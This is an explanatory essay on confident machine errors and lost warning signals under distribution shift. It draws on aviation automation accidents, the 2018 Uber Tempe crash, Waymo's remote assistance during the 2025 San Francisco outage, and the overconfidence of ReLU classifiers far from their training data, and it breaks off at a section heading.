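# Confident machine errors under distribution shift, and whether a warning signal can be restored

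## How a person's hesitation warns others, and why automation gives no such warning

A confident machine error is a wrong output that comes with a high score or in assured words. These errors are a familiar problem with neural networks, which learn a task from examples instead of following written rules. A network answers almost any input, even one quite unlike its examples, and a wrong answer can score as high as a right one. Researchers call a difference between the training examples and later inputs *distribution shift*. Two lines of work aim to warn users in such cases. Uncertainty estimation gives each answer a number that should fall when the answer is likely to be wrong, and out-of-distribution detection flags inputs that don't resemble the training data.

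People who work side by side seldom need a warning device, because an unsure colleague slows down, frowns or says "hang on", and somebody looks over. The worry that machines remove this cue is older than today's neural networks, and its best-known statement concerns aircraft. Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, argued in *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), a paper for a Royal Society meeting, that automated equipment in cockpits and factories worked well in normal conditions but gave its operators too little feedback, so they learned of trouble only when the equipment could no longer cope. He disagreed with the common complaint that there was too much automation. In his view, the equipment was powerful enough to take over control, but not to handle every abnormality or keep its operators informed as a colleague would. The paper was published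 as *Problem of Automation* (1990), and some fifteen years later Norman added a note on his website that it still applied, especially as automation moved into cars.

### The China Airlines 747

Norman's leading case was China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747 flying from Taipei to Los Angeles in February 1985. According to Norman, an outer engine slowly lost power and the autopilot compensated until it reached its limit, leaving the crew no time to find the cause before the aircraft rolled over and dived 31,500 feet. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), which reconstructed the flight from its data recorder, supports his account of the autopilot but not of the crew.

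The aircraft was cruising at 41,000 feet, nearly ten hours into its flight, with 274 people aboard. In light turbulence the automatic throttle pulled all four engines back and then pushed them forward again. Three responded, but the fourth, on the outer right wing, stayed near idle from about 10:11 and flamed out at 10:12:42. Uneven thrust makes an aircraft swing and roll towards the dead engine, and a pilot would counter this mainly with the rudder. The 747's autopilot did not use the rudder. It could hold the right wing up only by turning the control wheel, and it could turn the wheel no further than 22.9 degrees.

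| Time | Control wheel | Bank of the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | about 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | about 20° left | about 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | about 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | still at the limit | level |
| 10:14:33 | about 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | about 20° left; the captain disconnects the autopilot | 64° right |

For nearly three minutes, the wings stayed almost level while the wheel turned slowly to its stop. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the wheel returned to centre within seconds. The aircraft rolled through a full circle and fell more than 10,000 feet in the next 33 seconds. The captain regained control at about 9,500 feet, after the aircraft came out of the cloud and he could see the horizon. The dive tore off parts of the tail and seriously injured two people.

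The flight engineer had told the captain that the engine was not responding and then that it had flamed out, and the NTSB judged that the crew had "more than enough time" to prevent the upset. The same engine had lost thrust on two flights in the preceding four days, and both times the aircraft went on to its destination. But the captain did not know how much correction the autopilot was applying. Until 10:14, the heading had drifted by only about four degrees, and the attitude indicator, which shows bank and pitch, showed the aircraft nearly level. Only the turning control wheel showed that the situation was getting worse. It was outside the captain's usual scan of the instruments, and his hands were not on it.

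Norman and the investigators drew different lessons from this. The Board gave the probable cause as the captain's preoccupation with the malfunction and his failure to monitor his instruments, with over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor, and it issued no recommendations. His training manual called for trimming the rudder and disconnecting the autopilot after an engine failure, and he had done neither. Norman would have changed the autopilot. The Board's analysis partly supports him, since it found that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. But from 10:14 the attitude indicator did show the roll, and it was right beside the airspeed indicator the captain was staring at. He missed it until he disconnected the autopilot, so he might well have missed another dial too.

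### A silent autopilot and a talking first officer

Norman proposed a remedy closer to conversation than to another dial, and he argued for it with two thought experiments. In one, an airline captain hands control to the autopilot, and in the other, to the first officer, who flies by hand. To the captain, both are automation, because someone or something else is flying. If an engine slowly fails or fuel leaks, the autopilot makes a steady stream of corrections that the crew will notice only by chance. A first officer making the same corrections would probably remark, "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more," and wonder aloud why.

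The remark works as a warning even though it contains no diagnosis. Norman supported this point with a report that a captain filed with NASA's voluntary reporting scheme in 1987. At 35,000 feet, the second officer, who managed the fuel system, said that he was feeding all three engines from one tank but the level in another was falling, and he didn't know why. The captain sent him to look at the wing through a cabin window, and meanwhile noticed that the control wheel was cocked to the right. When the first officer disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft began to roll. Fuel was streaming from the wing, and the two sides were already about 2,000 pounds out of balance. The autopilot had been correcting for the imbalance, and nobody had noticed the wheel until the second officer mentioned the gauge.

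This evidence is thin, and Norman said he still planned a formal experiment on the comparison. He did take part in an informal re-run of the fuel leak in a NASA Boeing 727 simulator, where the second officer also missed the wheel, although he had read the report of the original incident. The Flight 006 record also complicates the picture of the helpful first officer. The 747's first officer told the captain that the airspeed was falling and, at about the moment the captain disconnected the autopilot, that the aircraft was banking right. He had been on the radio asking for a lower altitude, and he wasn't making the corrections himself, so he couldn't feel them grow. Norman's imagined first officer is useful because his hands are on the controls. The NTSB similarly thought the captain would probably have been more alert to the growing forces if he had been flying by hand.

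Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described the mechanism some years before Norman. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she pointed out that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure. A controller cancels the deviations an operator would notice, so no trend appears until it is beyond control. Human control gives observers more information. When an inexperienced operator moves an industrial process to a new setting, the output swings back and forth around the target, while an expert brings it smoothly to the new level, and anyone watching the trace can tell the two apart. Engineers often list gradual decline under strain among the advantages of people over machines. Bainbridge advised against copying it in automatic systems, which she wrote "should fail obviously", because a gradual decline is hard to spot from outside.

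An operator also cannot make up for the missing cue by watching more closely. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. She doubted that an operator could check a fast computer's decisions in real time. She saw no use in warning a person about a process that can fail within seconds, and called for a reliable automatic response instead.

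Norman attributed the missing feedback partly to designers' insensitivity, but mainly to the fact that the automation doesn't need it. A designer asked to build a device that holds an aircraft level is finished once the device does that. A human crew produces much of its feedback as a by-product, without anyone having to design it. Norman took an example from Shoshana Zuboff's study of a modern paper mill. Its operators had once walked the floor, where they could smell and hear the process. Now they sat above it in a soundproof glass room, with meters that gave them less information than smell had.

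He also explained why adding more alarms would not be enough. Each instrument of the time sounded a buzzer when a reading crossed a single threshold, and the buzzers were so numerous and unreliable that they caused problems themselves. He conceded that any competent programmer could write a monitor to detect a wheel that keeps turning or a tank that drains when it should not. But the next problem would involve another system and a slightly different anomaly, and nobody knew how to solve the general case. The difficulty he described in 1989 is also the difficulty of distribution shift, where some of the most important failures are ones the designer did not think of and so could not write an alarm for.

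### The captain whose silence nobody read

Norman's next case shows that the cue can also be lost without automation. In June 1979 an Air New England commuter aircraft crashed on its approach to an airport on Cape Cod, killing the captain and seriously injuring the first officer and six passengers. The first officer had called out that the approach was too low, and the captain had not answered. But this captain hardly ever answered, though the airline's rules required it. He also often flew low, and he was the president of the airline and had just hired the first officer. Norman suggested that the captain was incapacitated and possibly already dead of a heart attack. According to the Aviation Safety Network, the Board could not establish conclusively why the crew failed to react, but it believed that the captain's degraded physical condition had seriously impaired him, and it also faulted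 the crew's coordination.

To judge how unusual this was, investigators turned to an earlier United Airlines simulator study in which captains pretended, without dramatic signs, to become incapacitated while flying an approach. A quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground. Other crew members took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise and correct the problem, and first officers were markedly reluctant to take over from the captain.

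A person's silence can mislead as badly as an autopilot's, because silence is a warning only when people normally speak. If a crew always answers callouts, one missing answer is alarming. In the Air New England cockpit, the first officer's callouts went unanswered on every flight, so he could not tell from the silence that anything was wrong.

### What hesitation reveals, and what it misses

The argument so far assumes that people's behaviour reveals their doubt, and psychologists have good evidence for at least part of this. In *Are you sure?*, Bontje and Zgonnikov (2024) list two of the most robust findings about confidence in decisions. Confidence rises with the strength of the evidence for the chosen option, and it falls as the decision takes longer. Most of the support for these findings comes from simple laboratory tasks, so they asked whether the findings hold for a driver turning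 left across oncoming traffic.

Seventeen licensed drivers each drove five simulated routes with 20 intersections per route. Four-fifths of the intersections were left turns, about 1,360 in all. A truck blocked the view at each intersection, then pulled away to reveal a car 70 or 90 metres off and 5.5 or 6.5 seconds from arriving. The driver pressed one button to go or another to wait, made the turn, and then rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Longer decisions went with lower ratings, but the correlation was only −0.27, so decision time accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation in confidence. With the size of the gap held constant, each extra second of decision time went with a rating roughly three-quarters of a point lower.

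An onlooker who timed the drivers' decisions would judge their confidence less well than that last figure suggests, because drivers took longer over larger gaps, and those who went ahead in a larger gap were also more confident. Drivers' movements also gave some information about their confidence. After a confident decision to go, they cut the corner, passing closer to the centre of the intersection. They did not drive faster when they were more confident than usual, although people who tended to report high confidence also tended to drive slightly faster. After a decision to wait, their steering and speed had no detectable link to their confidence.

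The usual explanation for the link between confidence and decision time is that a person accumulates evidence until there is enough to act on. In Bontje and Zgonnikov's version, a running total x starts near zero and changes at a rate α(g − θ), plus random noise. The quantity g is the number of seconds until the car arrives plus its distance in metres multiplied by a weight β; θ is the critical gap, and α sets the strength of the evidence relative to the noise. The driver goes when x reaches an upper boundary and waits when it reaches a lower one. The fitted values were about 0.109 for β and 14.0 for θ. When the car first appears 5.5 seconds and 70 metres away, g is 13.1, and the total drifts towards waiting. At 6.5 seconds and 90 metres, g is 16.3, and the total drifts towards going. At 6.5 seconds and 70 metres, g is 14.1, almost exactly the critical value, so at first the total changes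 mostly because of noise. The boundaries also close in as the car approaches, so a driver who decides later does so on less evidence. If confidence depends on the total at the moment of choice, slower decisions are therefore less confident.

However, that simple account did not fit best. The most accurate of four candidate models calculated confidence from the running total a second after the button press. Its typical error was 0.107 points on the five-point scale, against 0.403 for the same model without the extra second. Some of a person's doubt therefore seems to arise after the decision, so watching for a pause beforehand would miss it. The study also did not score the turns as right or wrong, so it links hesitation to confidence but not to error.

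Leusmann, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Uncertainty Loop of Human-Robot Interaction*, cite experiments that Susan Brennan and Maurice Williams published in 1995, in which listeners made reasonable estimates of how sure a speaker was from intonation and filled pauses such as "um". Leusmann and colleagues add that shrugs, frowns, hesitation and upturned palms matter even more than the words, and that people mostly produce and pick up these signs without thinking about it. This is an advantage over any alarm, because people often show doubt even when they don't want to admit it.

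Many human errors come without hesitation, though. People lock their keys in the car without pausing. Bainbridge mentions making operators keep a log so that they pay attention, and observes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. During the dive of Flight 006, both pilots concluded that their attitude indicators had failed. The flight engineer concluded that the three remaining engines had flamed out as well, and went on to the next step of the emergency checklist. The NTSB found that the instruments had most likely been right and that the three engines had run throughout. No pause revealed these misjudgements, and the crew, under forces of up to five times gravity, had no chance to look for one. Hesitation warns of only some human errors, so a machine that hesitated as people do would still let many errors through.

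### From hesitation to a number

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, seem to lack even this imperfect link between confidence and accuracy. Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* that human errors cluster at the edges of what a person knows, get worse with tiredness or distraction, and often come with an admission of ignorance. Someone who is bad at calculus, for example, will tend to answer calculus questions with "I don't know". They argue that a language model's errors are instead scattered across subjects, and that the model is just as confident when it is completely wrong as when it is right.

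The essay offers no measurements to support this claim, and one of its own remedies seems to conflict with it. Schneier and Sanders suggest asking a model the same question several times in slightly different ways and combining the replies. That can help only if wrong answers vary more between attempts than right ones do, and a user could measure that difference even if every reply sounds equally assured. The claim may therefore be true of the model's tone but false of the model as a whole. Testing it requires more exact terms than "confident".

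A machine's *confidence* is the number a model attaches to its answer, or the degree of certainty its words express, rather than a feeling. A *confident error* is a wrong output with high confidence. An input is *out of distribution* when it is unlike the training data, for example because it shows a new kind of object, concerns a new field of knowledge, or is a badly degraded image.

*Calibration* is agreement between confidence and results. A model is calibrated at 80 per cent confidence if, in a large batch of answers given that confidence, 80 per cent are right. *Discrimination* is how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers usually measure it with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value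 of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. In these terms, Schneier and Sanders claim that a language model's confidence has an AUROC of about 0.5. *Deferral* means handing a case to a person whenever a score passes a preset threshold.

None of these quantities is yet a *warning signal*, which must track error, be something another person can perceive, and come early enough for that person to act. The cockpit cases fail for different reasons. The turning wheel on the 747 tracked the trouble, and it stood at about 20 degrees for 100 seconds before the captain disconnected the autopilot, but nobody looked at it. The first officer's remark about the bank was accurate and audible but came too late. The Air New England captain's silence was plain to the man beside him, but it was constant and so did not track anything.

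Suppose two language models answer the same 100 questions and each gets 80 right. Model A gives every answer 80 per cent confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores give no warning of errors. Every right answer ties with every wrong one, so its AUROC is 0.5 and no threshold can pick out the 20 errors. Model B gives each right answer 99 per cent confidence and each wrong one 90 per cent. Its average confidence is 97.2 per cent against 80 per cent accuracy, so it is badly overconfident, yet its AUROC is 1. If every answer below 95 per cent were deferred to a person, that person would receive exactly the 20 wrong answers.

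Model B's user has to know where to set the threshold, though. A seemingly prudent cut-off of 85 per cent would defer nothing. The user can find the right threshold only from past answers that somebody has checked, and these may be a poor guide under distribution shift. Suppose that the next 100 questions come from an unfamiliar subject and both models get only 50 right. If Model A still reports 80 per cent each time, it is no longer calibrated. If Model B now gives 99 per cent to half of its wrong answers, 25 errors pass the threshold with the model's highest score, and its AUROC drops from 1 to 0.75.

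## A test car that gave no warning in 2018, and robotaxis that ask for help

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own experimental driving software, and an Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if something went wrong. The software repeatedly changed its label for the woman as the car approached her, but the operator had no visible clue to this like the control wheel that the pilots of the China Airlines 747 could have seen turning further and further.

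### The last six seconds

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives a second-by-second record of the crash. The car carried a lidar, which measures distance with laser light, along with eight radars and eleven cameras. The software combined their readings and labeled each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", which meant unknown. It then predicted the object's path from a typical goal for that label and the object's earlier positions, called its tracking history. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane was normally given the goal of continuing along that lane. An "other" object had no goal, so the software treated it as standing still.

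Whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded its tracking history and began again, as if the object had only just appeared.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label for the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | vehicle (from radar) | none |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | other (from lidar) | standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
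| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | switches several times between vehicle and other | switches between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | other | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, directly ahead |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | bicycle | unchanged; an alert sounds |

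The woman was walking across the road the whole time, but whenever the software relabeled her, it discarded the record of her movement. When a label lasted long enough to calculate a path, the software predicted that she would travel along the lane beside the car, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, none of its predictions put her in the car's way.

At that point the software planned to steer around her on the right. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and the situation met Uber's definition of an emergency, which was one that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g) or applying the brakes very abruptly. In an emergency the software delayed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard and calculate another path, or the operator could take over. Uber told the investigators that it had added this delay, which it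 called action suppression, because it feared that false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. No alert sounded when the delay began.

When that second ended, braking within Uber's limits could no longer prevent the collision. The software braked hard only if that would prevent a crash, not to make one less severe, so it sounded an alert and began slowing the car gradually. The operator took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph, and braked after the impact.

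### Changing labels in a steady car

The record contains labels but no confidence scores, so nobody can tell from it whether the software ever gave its answer a low score. But a system that gives several different answers about one object within four seconds is unsure in a practical sense, and an engineer could use the number of changes as a measure of uncertainty. The changing labels did not affect how the car drove. It stayed between 44 and 45 mph until about 2.5 seconds before impact, then slowed slightly, only because its route included a right turn at the next junction. A human driver who could not make out a shape ahead might have eased off the accelerator, and a passenger would have felt it. The tablet on the Uber dashboard showed the route and the car's progress, and nothing it displayed in those seconds called for a response.

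The changing labels failed one condition of a warning signal, since nobody in the car could perceive them. It is harder to judge from a single crash whether they tracked error. Every label here was wrong, but labels may also change for distant objects that turn out to be harmless, and an alert at each change would then have sounded constantly. Uber was worried about this kind of nuisance when it added the one-second delay.

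Timing would also have been tight. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped short of the woman by braking fully about two seconds before impact. Earlier on the trip, an alert had sounded because the software was disengaging, and the operator had taken control three seconds later. If she had needed three seconds again, an alert would have had to sound about five seconds before impact. Only the first change of label, at 5.2 seconds, was that early. The NTSB's figure is cautious because a braking car takes longer to cover the remaining distance, so the change at 4.2 seconds might also have been early enough. The rapid switching that began at 3.8 seconds probably came too late for someone looking at a phone.

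### In what sense the pedestrian was unfamiliar

The woman was crossing about 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. Uber's software assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing a road only when they were near a crosswalk. It could still have predicted her path from her measured speed, but only if it had consistently labelled her a pedestrian, and it never gave her that label.

Uber knew that people jaywalk. It trained its operators on a closed course with motorised dummies standing in for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely met real ones. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The city of Tempe later counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists on the same stretch of road in 24 hours, although a nearby concert probably raised the numbers.

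Uber had therefore foreseen this kind of crossing, but it left the case out of the software and relied on the operator to handle it. Norman, by contrast, worried about failures that no designer had foreseen. It is unknown whether the crossing was also a case of distribution shift, because the crash data cannot show how many people pushing bicycles were among the software's training examples.

Uber later rewrote the parts that had failed. The software now keeps an object's history when the label changes, can predict that a pedestrian will cross outside a crosswalk, and brakes immediately in an emergency even if it can only reduce the force of the impact. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the September 2018 version of the software labelled the woman a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the car would have hit her and braked in time to avoid her. Uber ran this test itself and already knew the details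 of the crash, so the result is good evidence that it fixed these faults but weak evidence that the software would handle other unusual pedestrians.

### The operator and the company

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone, which was streaming a television show throughout the trip. It did not treat the missing signal as the main cause. The operator spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down towards the phone, and looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Her final glance began about six seconds before impact and lasted about five. The street lighting was good enough to see by, and the NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and react.

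But Uber had made inattention likely and done little to catch it. The operator had completed the same loop 73 times with the software driving, and the NTSB noted that people monitor automation worse the less often it fails. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. It filmed its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings, even though the checks it did make had caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy in less than a year. It had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. The NTSB listed these failings as contributing causes, along with Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the woman's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

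Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking, which might have saved her. It turned them off whenever its software was driving, partly because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the brakes would have come on at 1.4 seconds. The simulated car missed her in 17 of the variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. In a closed-course test with the same model, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety laboratory, found that the car either missed a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down a great deal before hitting it.

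Volvo's warning alone would probably not have helped this operator if she had again needed three seconds to respond. The benefit in the simulation came from the automatic braking, which is similar to what Bainbridge recommended for processes that fail too quickly for a person to step in.

### How a Waymo car asks a question

A robotaxi has nobody in the driver's seat, so a person who helps has to do it from a distance. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States, describes its method in *Fleet response* (2024), which gives examples of what triggers a request for help but no general rule. A car approaching a construction site with an odd arrangement of cones, for instance, might send a request to confirm which lane the cones are meant to close. The person who receives it sees live video from the car's outside cameras, which they can rewind, and a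 three-dimensional picture of what the software has detected.

The exchange is mostly questions and answers. Staff can mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, draw a path for it. In one of Waymo's illustrations, a car on a blocked, narrow street has to make room for a truck. The car does not normally cross private driveways, so the remote assistant gives it guidance to help it move further out of the way.

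The car's software keeps control throughout. It can reject the advice, and it keeps processing sensor data while it waits, so it often finds a way forward before anybody answers. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) adds that the assistants do not watch any car continuously and respond only when a car sends a request. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) describes an exception to the rule that staff only advise. A US-based team that handles crashes and other safety incidents can move a stopped vehicle.

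Unlike the Uber car, a robotaxi that asks for help passes its software's uncertainty to a person who has the pictures needed to resolve it. If the car can stop safely and wait, that person also has more time to answer, because a delay holds up traffic but doesn't cause a collision. This works as long as few cars need an answer at the same moment.

### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but in some cases the car also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it may go, and waits for the answer. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, according to its post *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage,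 but a spike in requests created a backlog.

Waymo (2026) gave a fuller timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. The first traffic signals failed at about noon, and for several hours its cars had no notable difficulty. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above normal and replies slowed. Some cars waited at dark intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 pm.

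Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The commission counts only stops in which the car cannot go on without outside help, but Waymo disputes that every stop needed it, saying some were due to ordinary congestion or other drivers. Waymo reported that more than 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, but that figure includes cars that moved off after a remote assistant had answered.

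People had to retrieve the remaining cars by hand. SFCTA, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, counted at least 63 retrievals, which agrees with Waymo's percentage. SFCTA also said that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, which does not agree with that percentage, and it seems to have mistaken the number of stops for the number of cars. It found that at least three Waymo cars obstructed emergency services. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and firefighters could not get past on the way to two fires, including the substation fire that had started the outage. At a city hearing described in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood pointed to fire trucks and buses stuck behind "helpless Waymos".

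People in the street could see that the cars were in trouble. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, described videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the road with their hazard lights flashing. A police officer beside a car could probably have judged in a moment whether it was safe to go, but the car had sent the question to a remote assistant who had other cars waiting.

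An example with invented figures shows how suddenly a backlog can begin. Suppose 40 assistants serve 800 cars and each answer takes one minute, so they can handle 40 requests a minute. On a normal day each car sends one request an hour, or about 13 a minute in all, and most get an immediate answer. In a power outage, each moving car sends a request every ten minutes. At first that makes 80 requests a minute, and the queue grows by 40 cars a minute. Waiting cars send no further requests, so the queue eventually stops growing, but by then half the fleet is standing still and each car waits about ten minutes for an answer. The stopped cars can block the streets even if every request is sensible and every answer is correct.

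Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, took a similar view in Fortune (2025). He explained that such cars generally stop and ask for help when they are unsure, and he saw an "operational management failure" by the company and no sign of a software fault in the cars. The way the assistance works can also be at fault. Stanford CIS, the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford's law school, noted that some robotaxis were blocking one another. To clear such a jam, staff may have to move certain cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each car as a separate case. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the outage also hit mobile phone networks, and a car that loses its connection cannot reach an assistant. Waymo attributed the problem to the number of requests, not to lost connections.

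### Staffing and reply times

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies about their remote staff. Waymo disclosed that it has about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is one assistant for about 43 cars, although some of the cars will be parked or charging and some of the staff belong to the crash team. The ratio means little unless we know how often the cars request help. Markey said none of the seven companies disclosed this, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

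Waymo also published typical one-way connection delays of about 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. These figures cover only the time data takes to travel. A car in a queue also waits for a person to become free, which can take thousands of times longer. Markey had asked for a measure that includes this wait, the average and worst time between a car's request and a human starting to deal with it. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, answered with a connection delay of 100 to 140 milliseconds and argued that figures on how often its staff step in could mislead because companies measure them differently.

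Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, gave no reply time either, but it said its trucks must remain safe if no assistant responds "for whatever reason", for instance by pulling off the motorway. This is a sounder safeguard than a fast connection because it doesn't depend on an assistant being free. But the vehicle has to stop out of the way of traffic. Waymo's cars in San Francisco also stopped when they were unsure, some of them in the middle of an intersection.

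Senator Markey's office argues that a fully driverless car needs much stricter safeguards on remote assistance than a car with a human backup at the wheel. The Tempe crash is a reason to qualify that comparison, because Uber's car had a human backup and she provided no protection during the critical five seconds.

### Fewer requests, and errors that send none

Waymo responded to the outage by reducing how often its cars ask for help. Staff now get an alert when requests about dead traffic lights suddenly increase, so they can act sooner, and Waymo can mark a whole district as blacked out. A car with this information has less reason to ask about each dark signal, and Waymo expects it to cross "more decisively".

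Whether this makes the cars safer depends on how the assistants had been answering. If they almost always told the car it could go, the requests added little but delay, but if they sometimes stopped a car from driving into danger, some of those checks are now gone. Waymo has not published how often an assistant told a car to wait. The 7,000 successful crossings do not settle the question, because Waymo did not separate the crossings an assistant had approved from the rest.

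The larger gap concerns errors that the software does not register as uncertain. A car that misreads a scene with a high confidence score sends no request, and because nobody watches the cars continuously, the assistants have no reason to look at it. Public debate turned to the limits of remote staff again in March 2026, after a shooting in Austin where a Waymo robotaxi was present. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) treated the incident as a sign of what remote supervision cannot do when a vehicle or the public needs urgent help. The assistants usually step in when a car sends a question, but an emergency may be obvious to everyone on the street before the car sends one.

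Remote assistance would have done little in Tempe for the same reason. Uber's software did not register danger until 1.2 seconds before the impact. Over Waymo's American connection, a request sent at that moment and its answer would have spent about 0.3 seconds in transit. That would have left a person about 0.9 seconds to open the video, understand the scene and reply, with no time for the car to brake.

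## Image classifiers given corrupted or unfamiliar pictures

Remote assistance for robotaxis depends on the software becoming less confident when its answers get worse. Image classifiers, neural networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, are a simple place to check for this. Researchers can blur thousands of pictures by a known amount, or show a network objects that are not on its list, and then compare its confidence with how often it is right.

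Corrupted and unfamiliar pictures can reveal different failures. Blurred photographs of dogs still have a correct label, and the danger is that a network's confidence drops less than its accuracy. If a network's classes are all animals, any label it gives a photograph of a kettle is wrong, so its confidence should be as low as possible.

### From scores to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier produces a score for each class, which can be any number, positive or negative. A formula called *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e, about 2.718, to the power of each score, which makes every result positive, and then divides each result by their total. For K classes with scores f_1 to f_K, the probability of class k is

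p_k = e^(f_k) / (e^(f_1) + e^(f_2) + … + e^(f_K))

The classifier answers with the most probable class, and that class's probability is its confidence. Dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to one for any picture, with no share for "none of these". If a classifier with only animal classes is shown a kettle, the animals' probabilities still add up to 100 per cent. The highest probability can never be below 10 per cent with ten classes, or below 50 per cent with two.

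Softmax confidence depends only on the differences between the scores, so adding 20 to every score leaves it unchanged. With two classes, the confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−g)), where g is the gap between the scores. A gap of 0.5 gives 62 per cent and a gap of 5 gives 99.3 per cent. A picture that matches both classes badly can therefore get the same confidence as one that matches both well.

### Confidence far from the training data

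In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that the confidence of ReLU networks keeps growing as inputs move away from the training data. These networks are very common and are named after the ReLU, an operation that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

An invented example shows how a network can become more confident as its input moves away from the training data. The network takes a single number x, gives "cat" a score of 0.05 times the ReLU of x, and always gives "dog" a score of 0. All its training examples had x between 0 and 10. At x = 10, the gap between the scores is 0.5 and the network's confidence in "cat" is 62 per cent. At x = 100, the gap is 5 and the confidence is 99.3 per cent. At x = 200, the confidence is 99.995 per cent. The calculation doesn't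 measure how far x is from the training examples.

The general proof follows the same pattern. ReLUs divide the input space into finitely many regions, and inside each region every score is a straight-line function of the input. Multiplying any input by larger and larger factors moves it along a straight path. The regions are convex, so a straight path that leaves one cannot return to it, and because there are finitely many, the path must eventually enter a region it never leaves. From there each score changes at a constant rate, the fastest-rising score pulls away from the others, and the confidence approaches 100 per cent.

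The theorem covers networks made of fully connected, convolutional and residual layers with ReLUs or close variants, and the usual pooling steps. It also requires that no two classes have identical weights in any region. The tiny network breaks this condition for negative x, where both scores are zero and confidence stays at 50 per cent however far x goes. Hein and colleagues thought this was very unlikely across the outer regions of a normally trained network. The result holds for almost every direction, but confidence can rise and fall before the path reaches its last region. The theorem doesn't cover transformers, because their attention layers multiply parts of the input together and so don't produce straight-line scores.

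Radial basis function networks, an older design, lack this property. Their scores fade with distance from the stored training examples, and Hein and colleagues proved that their probabilities approach an even split across the classes far from those examples.

Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem "does not directly apply" to images, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so no picture can be arbitrarily far from the others. To see how far out the effect begins, they multiplied random noise by a growing factor until a network reached 99.9 per cent confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network that reads handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. Most of these inputs had pixel values outside the permitted range. When the researchers forced the values back into range, the networks still classified at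 least 98 per cent of the inputs with more than 95 per cent confidence. These inputs are harsh noise that no camera would produce. A photograph of a street in fog is far closer to the training data, and the theorem does not cover it.

### Objects that are not on the list

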